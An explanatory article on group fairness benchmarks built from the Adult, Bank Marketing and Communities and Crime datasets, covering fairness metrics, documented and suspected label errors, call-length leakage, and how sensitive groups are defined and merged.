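# Group fairness benchmarks on the Adult, Bank Marketing and Communities and Crime datasets: label noise, tiny groups and the reliability of reported results

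## What is a group fairness benchmark, and how is a disparity computed?

In machine learning, group fairness concerns whether a classifier treats different groups of people alike. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. To check a classifier, researchers divide the people in a dataset by a sensitive attribute, such as race, age or sex, and compare how often it makes a given prediction or error in each group. The difference between these rates is the disparity, or gap. Researchers have built many methods for reducing these gaps, and they need data to test them on.

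Researchers often use one of three old public datasets. The best known is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which has 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The same repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) has 45,211 rows from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, and the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. Communities and Crime is much smaller. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,994 rows. Each row describes an American community instead of a person, and the task is to predict how much violent crime the community has. The reliability of a gap measured on any of these datasets depends on whether the recorded labels are right, how many members each group has, and how the groups were defined.

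### Training, validation and test data

A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed task and score, which lets researchers compare their models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the practice to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do whatever they like with the first, and ranking the results on the second. The test set is kept separate because a model can memorise the rows it was trained on, so a high score on those rows could reflect only memorisation. Ideally, every model would be tested on a large fresh sample, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) explain in *fairness and machine learning*, but collecting one is expensive. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data they already have and treat it as fresh.

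Most methods also have settings that somebody must choose. Choosing them by their test scores would spoil the test, hence a third part, the validation split. d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, use all three. They train a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on 50% of the rows. An automatic search tries out forests of different sizes and depths, along with different alterations of the training data, and scores each candidate on the 20% of rows in the validation split. The candidates with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness then go on to the remaining 30%, the test split. (One sentence of the paper has the search scoring its candidates on the test split, which would defeat the purpose. It is probably a slip, since the description of the procedure has the validation split.)

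The proportions vary, but *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) divides Adult and Bank Marketing 60/20/20. It stratifies the split by label and sensitive attribute so that each part gets the same mix of groups and labels. Without stratification, a small group's few positive cases can land mostly in one part by chance. A fifth of Communities and Crime is only about 399 communities, and each group within that part is smaller.

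Barocas and colleagues write that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, which ought to let models gradually fit the quirks of the test data. They found some reassurance in image recognition, where researchers rebuilt two well-known test sets from scratch. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones. But that evidence is about accuracy on large image collections, and it may not carry over to a gap between two groups in a table of 1,994 towns.

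### What a fairness method changes

Researchers usually sort the methods by when they intervene, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. Pre-processing methods alter the training data, for example by giving extra weight to members of a group that models tend to misclassify. FairRF does something similar by flipping the sensitive attribute of randomly chosen training rows. In-processing methods alter the training itself. One that Li and colleagues tested trains the classifier against a second model, an adversary, to weaken the link between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its outputs, for instance by switching low-confidence predictions.

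None of this should change the test rows. A reported improvement is a change in the predictions, and two of the three usual criteria compare those predictions with the labels as originally recorded.

### The three criteria

Y is the recorded label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction and S is the group. A label of 1 is called positive and a label of 0 negative. The positive label stands for an income above $50,000 in Adult, a deposit in Bank Marketing and a high rate of violent crime in Communities and Crime, so it is not necessarily a desirable outcome. P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is the share of Group A's members for whom the classifier predicts 1.

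Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The other two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity looks only at members with a positive label, and requires that the classifier find the same share of them in each group:

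P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)

That share is the true positive rate (TPR). Equalized odds adds the same requirement for members with a negative label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 0)

Here the share is the false positive rate (FPR), the proportion of negatively labelled members that the classifier predicts as positive. A classifier satisfies equalized odds only if both equations hold.

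Take an invented test set of forty people, twenty in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Label positive, prediction positive | 8 | 3 |
| Label positive, prediction negative | 2 | 1 |
| Label negative, prediction positive | 2 | 2 |
| Label negative, prediction negative | 8 | 14 |

Groups A and B have 20 members each. Group A has 10 positive labels, a base rate of 0.50, and Group B has 4, a base rate of 0.20. In Group A, the classifier predicts positive for 8 of the 10 positives and 2 of the 10 negatives, or 10 members in total. In Group B, it predicts positive for 3 of the 4 positives and 2 of the 16 negatives, or 5 members in total.

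| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap | Uses the recorded label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions (demographic parity) | 10/20 = 0.50 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| TPR (equal opportunity, equalized odds) | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.05 | Yes |
| FPR (equalized odds) | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 0.075 | Yes |

So the same predictions look badly unequal by demographic parity and nearly equal by equal opportunity.

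The last column of the table matters because changing just one of the forty labels can substantially change the equal opportunity gap, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the one positive member of Group B whom the classifier missed was really negative. Then Group B has three positives, the classifier found all of them, and its TPR is 1.00. The equal opportunity gap rises from 0.05 to 0.20, in Group B's favour. Suppose instead that one of Group B's two false alarms was really positive. Then its TPR is 4/5 = 0.80 and the gap is zero. The demographic parity gap stays at 0.25 in both cases.

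Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, which Le Quy and colleagues consider its main disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues had already made two related objections. First, a classifier can satisfy the criterion by selecting people with positive labels in one group and random people in the other. In the example, it could select all ten positives in Group A and ten random members of Group B, for a gap of zero. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. If every prediction matched its label, the rates of positive predictions would equal the base rates, 0.50 and 0.20, and the gap would be 0.30, worse than the imperfect classifier's 0.25.

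Both objections depend on the labels being correct. If some labels are wrong, a classifier that matches every label repeats the errors and still has a gap of zero on equal opportunity and equalized odds. Demographic parity is computed without the test labels, so errors in them don't affect the measurement, but errors in the training labels can still affect it through the classifier's predictions.

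Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and label, not on the model's internals or the other columns. They argued that a sample gives that distribution very accurately if groups and labels are reasonably well balanced, so they chose to "ignore the effect of finite sampling". But a TPR calculated from very few people, such as the four used for Group B in the invented table, can be inaccurate.

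### One criterion, several numbers

Papers turn these equations into scores in slightly different ways. For equalized odds, Le Quy and colleagues add the TPR gap and the FPR gap, for a score between 0 and 2. Li and colleagues take the mean of the two gaps, which they call the average odds difference, for a score between 0 and 1. The example scores 0.125 on the first scale and 0.0625 on the second. The papers also differ in whether they keep the sign of a gap. Le Quy and colleagues subtract the protected group's rate of positive predictions from the other group's, so a negative number means that the other group is worse off. Li and colleagues report absolute values, which don't show which group is worse off.

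The choice of which class to code as 1 can also change the reported disparity. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) treats a low crime rate as the positive outcome in Communities and Crime, whereas other work codes high crime as 1. Swapping the codes doesn't change the absolute demographic parity gap. It doesn't change equalized odds either, because the TPR and FPR gaps only switch roles. Equal opportunity does change, because the new TPR is one minus the old FPR. The new equal opportunity gap is therefore the old FPR gap, which is 0.075 in the example instead of 0.05. Two papers can therefore both report "equal opportunity" on this dataset when one measures errors on low-crime towns and the other measures errors on high-crime towns.

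Then there is the make-up of the test set. A group's rate of positive predictions is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR:

P(Ŷ = 1) = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

In the example, Group B's rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.25. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, were run on a test set where half of each group is positive, Group A's rate would stay at 0.50 and Group B's would rise to 0.4375. The demographic parity gap would fall from 0.25 to 0.0625 without the classifier becoming any fairer.

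Li and colleagues found a similar effect on real data. They compared traditional fairness methods with newer ones that use a large language model to make the predictions, and the traditional methods did better on both fairness and accuracy. Earlier studies had reported good results for the language models, but typically on test sets artificially balanced to have equal proportions of each group and label. When Li and colleagues ran the language-model methods on both balanced and unbalanced test sets, balancing alone improved the fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4%. The arithmetic above would explain at least part of that improvement for demographic parity.

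### How the tables became standard

Researchers use these datasets largely because they are convenient. David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets for machine learning experiments in the 1980s, and in 1987 he made them available for download as what became the UCI repository. It was easy to use and let researchers compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Using a well-known dataset also protects them from the suspicion that they picked data to suit their method. Barocas and colleagues remark that ignorance of the subject almost counts as a virtue under this system, since a researcher can test a method on Bank Marketing without knowing anything about how deposits are sold in Portugal.

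Fairness research also needs a column for the sensitive attribute, and few public datasets have one. Adult records age, sex and race. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues report that the earliest fairness paper they could find that used Adult was by Calders and colleagues in 2009, who chose it partly for its sensitive attributes. An earlier fairness paper had used German Credit, another UCI dataset, which has only 1,000 rows and was used less afterwards. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues tested on Adult an influential method that re-encodes data to satisfy demographic parity while keeping as much other information as possible. Later researchers adopted the method as a standard baseline, which gave them a reason to test their own methods on Adult too. Two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, then included Adult among their few standard examples. By 2021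 Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

They published a set of larger, newer census datasets to replace Adult, but Adult is still widely used. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies from a literature search that they last updated in September 2025. Adult appears in 48 of them, more than any other dataset, and Bank Marketing comes fourth with 27. Their search terms were "software" and "fairness", so the counts cover only the software engineering side of the field. Averaged or summed versions of equalized odds appear in 26 of the studies, demographic parity in 25 and equal opportunity in 24.

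*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) still tests its method on both Adult and Bank Marketing, and calls them central to the fairness literature. Communities and Crime is less common, and is not among the nine datasets that Nepomuceno and Petrillo list. But *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), a collection meant to make fairness experiments more reliable, includes it alongside Adult and four versions of Bank Marketing. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) uses it to rank communities by violent crime, with the poverty rate as the sensitive attribute, where most other papers would use race.

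## What do the three datasets contain, and how reliable are their labels?

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare a classifier's predictions with the recorded labels, so a gap on either criterion is only as reliable as those labels. Adult's labels come from survey responses, Bank Marketing's from a bank's own records, and Communities and Crime's from police statistics. Some errors in these datasets are documented, meaning that someone has found them in the data or the compilers have acknowledged them. Others are only suspected, meaning that there is good reason to expect them but nobody has counted them.

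Most of the basic figures below come from Le Quy and colleagues.

| | Adult | Bank Marketing | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row is | a respondent to a 1994 US survey | a client whom a Portuguese bank telephoned | a US community |
| Rows | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) | 45,211 (41,188 in another version) | 1,994 (2,215 in a fuller version) |
| Missing values | in 3,620 rows | none listed | police survey data missing for 1,675 communities |
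| Positive labels | about 24% | 11.7% | 6.1% with Le Quy and colleagues' cut-off |
| The label records | income above $50,000, according to the survey | whether the client took out a term deposit | a high rate of violent crime in 1995, according to police figures |

### Adult

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from US census data and donated it to the UCI repository in 1996 (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*). The documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues used the documentation of a related dataset to trace the source to the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households.

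Ding and colleagues then tried to rebuild Adult from the survey, which has more than 400 candidate variables. Adult's documentation doesn't name any of them, so for each of Adult's 15 columns they looked up likely candidates and translated the survey's codes into Adult's by hand. They accepted a candidate only if every row in Adult had a counterpart in the survey that agreed on that column and on all the columns they had already matched. Thirteen columns passed. The exceptions were country of origin, where every row fit only after they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and fnlwgt, a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample representative of the US population. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult. They think the difference arose because Kohavi and Becker used fnlwgt to decide which rows to keep, a step the reconstruction could not reproduce.

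The income label is among the thirteen columns that matched, which is good evidence that nobody scrambled the labels between the survey and the repository. Such accidents do happen. In German Credit, another popular fairness dataset, one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Nobody can recover an applicant's sex from that code, but Fabris and colleagues found researchers still using sex as the sensitive attribute years after corrected documentation had appeared.

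Even if Adult's income labels accurately copy the survey answers, some may be wrong, because the survey relied on what people told the interviewers. Fabris and colleagues write that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and that this is a common concern at the Census Bureau. They cite earlier research for the general tendency but don't estimate how many of Adult's labels it affects.

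The label errors probably run in one direction, because under-reporting can turn a positive label into a negative one but never the reverse. It changes the label only when it moves the reported income across the $50,000 line, so someone who earns $52,000 and reports $48,000 gets the wrong label, while someone who earns $80,000 and reports $70,000 still gets the right one. The share of wrong labels should therefore be well below the share of wrong incomes, with most of the errors among people who earn a little over $50,000. Counting the errors directly would require tax or payroll records for the same people. An easier first step would be to count the respondents who reported an income just under $50,000, since their labels are the most likely to be wrong. Adult doesn't allow this because it has only two income classes, but Ding and colleagues' reconstruction includes income in dollars.

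Under-reporting would matter more for fairness research if one group under-reported more than another, because the label noise would then depend on group. Fabris and colleagues make that argument about COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, but they don't show that it holds for Adult.

A second suspected source of error is imputation, which means filling in missing answers with estimates. Statistical agencies often do this before they release survey data. If the Census Bureau did so for incomes in the 1994 survey, some of Adult's labels are based on estimated incomes. Adult has no column that marks these rows, so researchers who work only with the UCI file can't exclude them.

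It also isn't entirely clear which income Adult's label refers to. KDD Census-Income, the related dataset that helped Ding and colleagues, has 299,285 rows from the 1994 and 1995 surveys and the same $50,000 line. Le Quy and colleagues quote a warning from its documentation that its label may behave differently from Adult's because it uses total personal income rather than adjusted gross income. This implies that Adult uses adjusted gross income, a tax figure calculated after certain deductions. Kohavi helped create both datasets, so the warning deserves some weight. The two definitions could give different labels for people close to $50,000, and it may be slightly inaccurate to describe the task as predicting what a person earns.

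The missing values are better documented. They affect 3,620 rows, or 7.4%, and only three columns: type of employer (2,799 rows), occupation (2,809) and country of origin (857). Many researchers delete these rows, while others keep them or don't say what they did. Deletion raises the share of positive labels from 23.9% in the full dataset to 24.8% in the 45,222 complete rows. This implies that only about one in eight of the deleted people has a positive label, about half the usual rate, so deletion disproportionately removes people with low recorded incomes.

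Two other flaws affect the input columns, not the label. The Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to keep wealthy respondents from being identified, so gains of $100,000 and $10 million look the same. Most fairness papers also treat all rows equally or, like Le Quy and colleagues, drop the survey weight, fnlwgt. Without the weights, a gap on Adult describes only the people in the file, although the original survey was designed to allow estimates for the 1994 US population.

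### Bank Marketing

Le Quy and colleagues report that Bank Marketing has no missing values. About 5,290 of its 45,211 clients took out a deposit. Another version, with 41,188 rows, has the same name, so a paper needs to specify which one it used.

The Bank Marketing label is probably the most reliable of the three, because a bank should know who opened a deposit and the client doesn't have to remember or disclose anything. Le Quy and colleagues describe no errors in it, although they didn't audit the bank's records.

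It is less clear how far the label applies beyond the campaign. The column that counts the bank's contacts with each client during the campaign has a minimum of 1, so the table has no labels for clients the bank never called. If the staff called the people they thought most likely to say yes, error rates measured on this table may not hold for the bank's other clients. Someone who declined on the phone but opened a deposit at a branch months later would presumably still be labeled "no". That is an error if the task is to predict who wants a deposit, but not if it is to predict the result of a call.

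The absence of missing values is also a little misleading. One column gives the number of days since the bank last contacted the client in an earlier campaign, and its values run from −1 to 871. The −1 must be a code, most likely for clients with no earlier contact. A program that treats the column as an ordinary number will place these clients next to those contacted yesterday. Le Quy and colleagues' analysis has this problem, because it puts −1 in the same category as all other values up to 30 days.

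The most serious flaw is the column for the length of the last call, in seconds. Le Quy and colleagues found that 1.5% of calls under two minutes ended with a deposit, compared with 48.4% of calls over ten minutes. They comment that clients will often say yes if the staff can keep them talking for more than ten minutes. It seems at least as likely that clients stay on the line to hear the terms because they already want a deposit, and hang up if they don't want one.

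Either way, nobody knows how long a call will last until it is over, and by then the client has usually given an answer. A bank using a classifier to decide whom to call would not yet have this column. Machine learning researchers use the term leakage for inputs that contain information unavailable when the prediction is needed. Leakage makes the labels look much easier to predict than they are.

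Even if the labels are correct, the leak still affects fairness results. A classifier that uses call length will make fewer errors than one that doesn't, and different ones. Its TPR and FPR gaps describe a system that no bank could use to choose whom to call. The gaps could also reflect differences in how people behave on the phone. If interested older clients tend to have longer calls than interested younger ones, the classifier will correctly identify a larger share of the older subscribers. This would produce a TPR gap in their favour that might vanish without the column.

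Researchers can reasonably defend keeping the column because a benchmark is for comparing methods, and every method gets the same leak. This defence works if the methods rank in the same order with and without the column, which a researcher can check by running the experiment both ways. It doesn't justify treating the size of a gap as a finding about bank marketing.

### Communities and Crime

Michael Redmond compiled Communities and Crime from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) has 1,994 communities and 122 columns to predict from. A fuller version, the repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), has 2,215 communities and gives the figures in their original units. The smallest community has 10,005 residents and the largest, New York City, has 7.3 million,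 but half have fewer than 23,000.

The original target in Communities and Crime is the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults recorded in 1995 per 100,000 residents. Fairness researchers turn it into two classes by choosing a cut-off, which determines the class balance. Le Quy and colleagues' cut-off makes 122 communities positive.

The documented error is in the counts of rape. States disagreed about how to count it, and 208 of the 2,215 communities have no figure. Adding up only the other three crimes would have made their violent crime rates too low, so Redmond left these communities out of the 1,994. Another 13 have no figure for assaults, bringing the number without a violent crime rate to 221, which is exactly the difference between 2,215 and 1,994.

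Leaving them out was sensible, but it removed a tenth of the communities, and not at random. Redmond notes that many were in the Midwest, particularly in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan, which together have 214 communities in the fuller version. That version covers 47 states and the District of Columbia, whereas Le Quy and colleagues count 46 states in the smaller one, so at least one state seems to be missing. Any racial gap measured on the smaller version's 1,994 communities largely leaves out a part of the country with its own pattern of segregation and policing.

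Going by the average rates in the fuller version, rapes make up only about 6% of the violent crimes in the label, while assaults make up about 65%. A community's assault rate correlates at 0.95 with its total violent crime rate, so the label is close to a measure of recorded assaults. If police departments differ in which fights they record as assaults, the label will differ too. Unlike a missing rape figure, this inconsistency would not show up as a blank in the data.

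That error is only suspected, but the reasoning behind it is familiar from COMPAS, whose label is supposed to show whether a defendant committed another crime but records whether the police arrested the person again. Fabris and colleagues point out that the two can differ in ways that depend on race, because policing varies from place to place. A classifier can then have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels and unequal ones on the real offences. Communities and Crime has the same weakness at the level of towns. The FBI's figures cover the crimes that police departments recorded, and the share recorded may vary with how heavily a town is policed and how willing residents are to call the police.

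The UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that the FBI has warned against using its figures to judge communities. One reason is that the crime rate divides all crimes in a town by the number of residents, so a town with many tourists or shoppers will look more dangerous than one with few visitors, other things being equal. This is a label error if the label is meant to measure how dangerous a place is to live in, but not if it is meant to measure crimes per resident.

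Chance also affects the labels, because they cover a single year. A town of 10,000 people with a typical rate of 374 violent crimes per 100,000 would have recorded about 37. If crimes happened independently, that count would vary by about six from year to year by chance, which changes the rate by around 60 per 100,000. A small town near the cut-off could therefore easily have received the other label in 1994 or 1996, though the effect is negligible for a large city.

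The input columns also have problems. The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so 1,675 of the 1,994 communities have no data from it. Researchers usually delete every column with missing values. In the fuller version, they would keep one column from the survey, the percentage of officers assigned to drug units. It has no missing values, even though the number of officers in drug units is missing for 1,872 communities. Somebody probably filled the blanks with zeros, in which case most zeros mean that the data is missing and only some mean that there is no drug unit.

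The values in the smaller version are also clipped. Redmond rescaled every numeric column to run from 0 to 1, and set any value more than three standard deviations above the average to 1. For violent crime, that limit is roughly 2,430 per 100,000, based on the figures in the fuller version. The most violent community recorded 4,877, but gets the same value as one with half that rate. Clipping therefore affects predictions of the rate itself, but not a two-class label, because the clipped communities are above the cut-off either way.

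Finally, the census inputs, including the columns for race, describe each community in 1990, while the label is based on crimes from 1995. If a town changed quickly in those years, the racial make-up in the data may not match its population in 1995.

### Do the datasets need cleaning?

Fabris and colleagues examined 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult, 26 used Communities and Crime and 19 used Bank Marketing. They criticise Adult's data as old and noisy, and they consider its task contrived, since it is hard to see who would need to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They conclude that readers should be sceptical of broad claims about the real world that rest on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

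Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) take a very different view in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*. They tested a new pre-processing method on five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and wrote that these benchmarks "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning" for fairness research because they are well established and many important studies have used them.

This is hard to accept as a description of the data, because Fabris and colleagues say that both Adult and COMPAS need their missing values handled, and that COMPAS also needs redundant columns removed. Popularity isn't evidence of quality either, since researchers often pick a dataset because earlier papers used it. Xiao and colleagues' own version of Adult has 7 input columns instead of 14, so someone had already decided which columns to leave out.

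Xiao and colleagues may only have meant that the files were ready to use, since they loaded the data through AI Fairness 360. A file that loads without errors can still have wrong labels. They also tested separately whether their method holds up with missing values, noise and outliers, so they clearly don't think that all data are clean.

Ordinary cleaning wouldn't fix those labels. A researcher can delete rows with blanks, drop the call-length column or recode a −1, but the UCI files don't show which respondents under-reported their income or how many assaults a police department failed to record. Finding that out takes outside information, like what Ding and colleagues found about Adult's origins. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tackling Documentation Debt* that fairness research is short of such information, partly because nobody wrote it down and partly because the people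 who need it never see it.

Cleaning also creates different datasets with the same name. Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, report results on an "Adult" with only 2,020 rows, about 4% of the original. They list 74% of the rows in one sex group, with a base rate of 0.59, and the rest in the other, with a base rate of 0.25. That makes about half of all labels positive:

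0.74 × 0.59 + 0.26 × 0.25 ≈ 0.50

| "Adult" as used by | Rows | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 48,842 | 23.9% |
| Le Quy and colleagues | 45,222 | 24.8% |
| Brahmbhatt and colleagues | 2,020 | about 50% |

The first two versions are similar enough that results on them should be roughly comparable. The third is a different test because its base rates for men and women differ by 0.34, so even a classifier that got every label right would have a demographic parity gap of that size.

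## How are race, age and sex turned into groups?

Two papers can use the same rows and labels and still report different gaps because they compare different groups. Of the sensitive attributes that researchers usually take from these datasets, only sex in Adult is already divided into two groups. For the others, researchers have to decide which categories to merge or where to split a numeric column.

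### Adult

The counts below come from Le Quy and colleagues, who counted men and women in all 48,842 rows but race and age groups only in the 45,222 rows without missing values.

| Attribute | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 32,650 men | 16,192 women |
| Race | 38,903 white | 6,319 non-white |
| Age | 35,066 aged 25 to 60 | 10,156 under 25 or over 60 |

Adult's race column has five categories: white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and other. Many fairness methods can handle only two groups, so researchers typically merge the last four into "non-white".

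Not every paper seems to compare white people with everyone else. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 14 datasets, uses the same 45,222 rows but gives the ratio of the two race groups as 1 to 9.20. The ratio of non-white to white people would be 1 to 6.16. Dividing the 38,903 white people by 9.20 gives a second group of about 4,230, which is too small to include everyone who isn't white. Most likely, *FFB* compares white people with Black people only and leaves about 2,090 people out of both groups. Either comparison would appear in a results table as the racial gap on Adult.

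Merging gives a larger group, whose rates depend less on chance, but it also replaces several rates with one weighted average. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for 25% of white people, 10% of Black people and 30% of people in the other three categories. (These rates are invented, but the group sizes are the ones above.) The rate for non-white people is then:

(4,230 × 0.10 + 2,090 × 0.30) / 6,320 ≈ 0.17

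The reported gap is about 8 percentage points, but Black people are 15 points behind white people and the other three categories are 5 points ahead. A fairness method could shrink the reported gap by raising the rate for those three categories further above 30%, without changing any predictions for Black people.

Classifiers also merge small groups with larger ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* sorts the people in Adult into sets with identical values in every column and finds 37% of non-white people in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Such small sets provide little evidence, so standard training methods rely on broader patterns from larger groups. This usually improves overall accuracy, but the paper argues that it loses what is distinctive about the small sets. Non-white people are therefore more likely to get predictions based on people unlike them, even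 before anyone merges the race categories to measure a gap.

The usual age grouping in Adult is stranger, because it puts 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds together. The grouping has some logic, since Le Quy and colleagues found that few people at either end of the age range earn more than $50,000. But the reasons presumably differ, because many of the young are just starting work and many of the old have retired. A classifier might find most of the high earners over 60 and miss most of those under 25, and a single TPR for the merged group would not show this.

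#### Columns that reveal sex

Some researchers remove the sensitive attribute from the inputs so that the classifier can't use it. In Adult this doesn't work well for sex, because two of the relationship column's six values are "husband" and "wife". A column that reveals information about another is called a proxy. Removing the sex column mainly hides the sex of people who aren't living with a spouse, so a classifier can still treat husbands and wives differently.

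Le Quy and colleagues warn about proxies in general, and give the example of postcodes that reveal race. But their analysis of Adult can't show that the relationship column is a proxy for sex, because they reduced it to "married" and "other" to save computing time, which puts husbands and wives in the same category. That recoding would be a reasonable way to remove the proxy while keeping the information about marriage. Other clues to sex would remain, since their analysis also links sex to education and working hours. Removing every related column could make the predictions much less accurate.

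Whatever researchers do with the inputs, they still need the original sex column to calculate the gap.

### Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing has no column for sex or race, so researchers use age or marital status instead. Le Quy and colleagues describe one grouping that compares clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, and another that compares married clients with the rest. In the FairRF experiments, d'Alosio and Moussa divided clients into young and old at 25, which puts those over 60 in the same group as those aged 25 to 60. They also used only 30,488 rows.

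| Groups | Sizes | Used or described by |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 60 / under 25 or over 60 | 43,214 / 1,997 | Le Quy and colleagues |
| Old / young, divided at 25 | 30,488 in total | d'Alosio and Moussa |
| Married / not married | 27,214 / 17,997 | Le Quy and colleagues |
| "Gender" and "race" | about 40,120 / 1,070 for each | Han and colleagues |

The last row is almost certainly a mistake. Han and colleagues' dataset summary lists gender and race as the sensitive attributes for Bank Marketing, both with a ratio of 1 to 37.58. The dataset has neither column, and two unrelated attributes would hardly divide 41,188 clients in exactly the same proportion. Their results table lists age for this dataset, so the summary probably has the right ratio under the wrong names. Grouping clients aged 25 to 60 against the rest would give a less lopsided ratio, about 1 to 22 in the larger version of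 the data, so a cut at 25 seems more likely. The error doesn't affect the experiments if the code used age, but anyone who relied on the summary could describe an age gap as a racial one.

#### Does age matter in this dataset?

Sources disagree about whether there is any age gap to correct. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one column to another means that the second depends on the first. An algorithm chooses the arrows that best explain the data, with a penalty for complexity. In their network, the label depends on the length of the last call, the month and the outcome of the previous campaign. No path leads from age or marital status to the label, and they conclude that neither affects it.

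The documentation for Lale, a Python library for machine learning, indicates the opposite, with a disparate impact of 0.84 for age. Disparate impact is the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the other, so 1 means no difference.

The size of the gap this implies depends on whether taking out a deposit counts as the favourable outcome, which the documentation doesn't specify. Suppose the larger age group takes out deposits at about the overall rate of 11.7%. If a deposit is the favourable outcome, the smaller group's rate is 0.84 × 11.7%, or 9.8%, and the gap is about 2 percentage points. If no deposit is the favourable outcome, 0.84 × 88.3%, or 74.2%, of the smaller group took out no deposit and 25.8% did, so the gap is about 14 points. The second reading looks more likely, because Han and colleagues' ordinary classifiers had a demographic parity gap of about 11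 points by age, although that gap varied a lot between runs.

The missing arrow is weaker evidence than these direct comparisons of rates. The smaller age group makes up only 4.4% of the clients in Le Quy and colleagues' version, so even a large difference in its behaviour would barely improve the network's overall fit, and the penalty for adding an arrow could easily outweigh that improvement. These sources don't compare rates by marital status, so it remains unclear whether those groups differ.

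### Communities and Crime

Communities and Crime records race as the percentage of a town's residents in each racial group. Following earlier papers, Le Quy and colleagues split the towns at 0.06 in the column for Black residents, which labels 1,038 towns "black" and 956 "non-black". They describe 115 of the 122 high-crime towns as communities "dominated by blacks".

That description is wrong. The column holds Redmond's rescaled and clipped values, not ordinary percentages, so a value of 0.06 means at most about 6% of residents, and probably less. A town could be more than 90% white and still count as "black". Lale uses the same threshold and names the resulting column "blackgt6pct", which could easily mislead readers in a similar way.

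The cut is probably attractive because it divides the towns almost evenly. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) also divides them by their share of Black residents, into groups of 1,032 and 962, but doesn't give a cut-off. Splitting towns by whether most of their residents are white would be more natural, but a cut at 50% would make one group much smaller, since about half the towns fall below a cut of 6% or less. A gap between majority-white towns and the rest also isn't comparable with a gap between the two near-equal halves, because it answers a different question.

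Although the towns are split evenly between the two groups, the high-crime labels are concentrated in the "black" towns. The figures above imply that 11.1% of these towns have a high-crime label, about fifteen times the rate of 0.7% (7 of 956) among the others. Lale gives a disparate impact of 0.888, which looks mild, but this must be because it treats low crime as the favourable outcome. On Le Quy and colleagues' counts, the low-crime rates are 88.9% and 99.3%, a ratio of about 0.90.

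#### Eighteen attributes at once

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, use 18 sensitive attributes for each town, covering race, income by race, language and immigration. Their reason for combining attributes is that a classifier can treat groups equally on each attribute alone and still treat the combinations very differently. Suppose four groups of equal size receive positive predictions at these invented rates:

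| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Non-white | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

There is no gap by sex or race alone, but white women and non-white men are 20 points behind the others. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

The drawback of combining attributes is that the groups shrink quickly. In Adult, four binary attributes give 16 combinations. Kim and colleagues found people in all 16, and only two contained 1% of the rows or less. In Communities and Crime, 18 binary attributes give 262,144 possible combinations for only 1,994 towns. The towns fall into 1,180 of these, an average of fewer than two each, and only five combinations have 20 towns or more.

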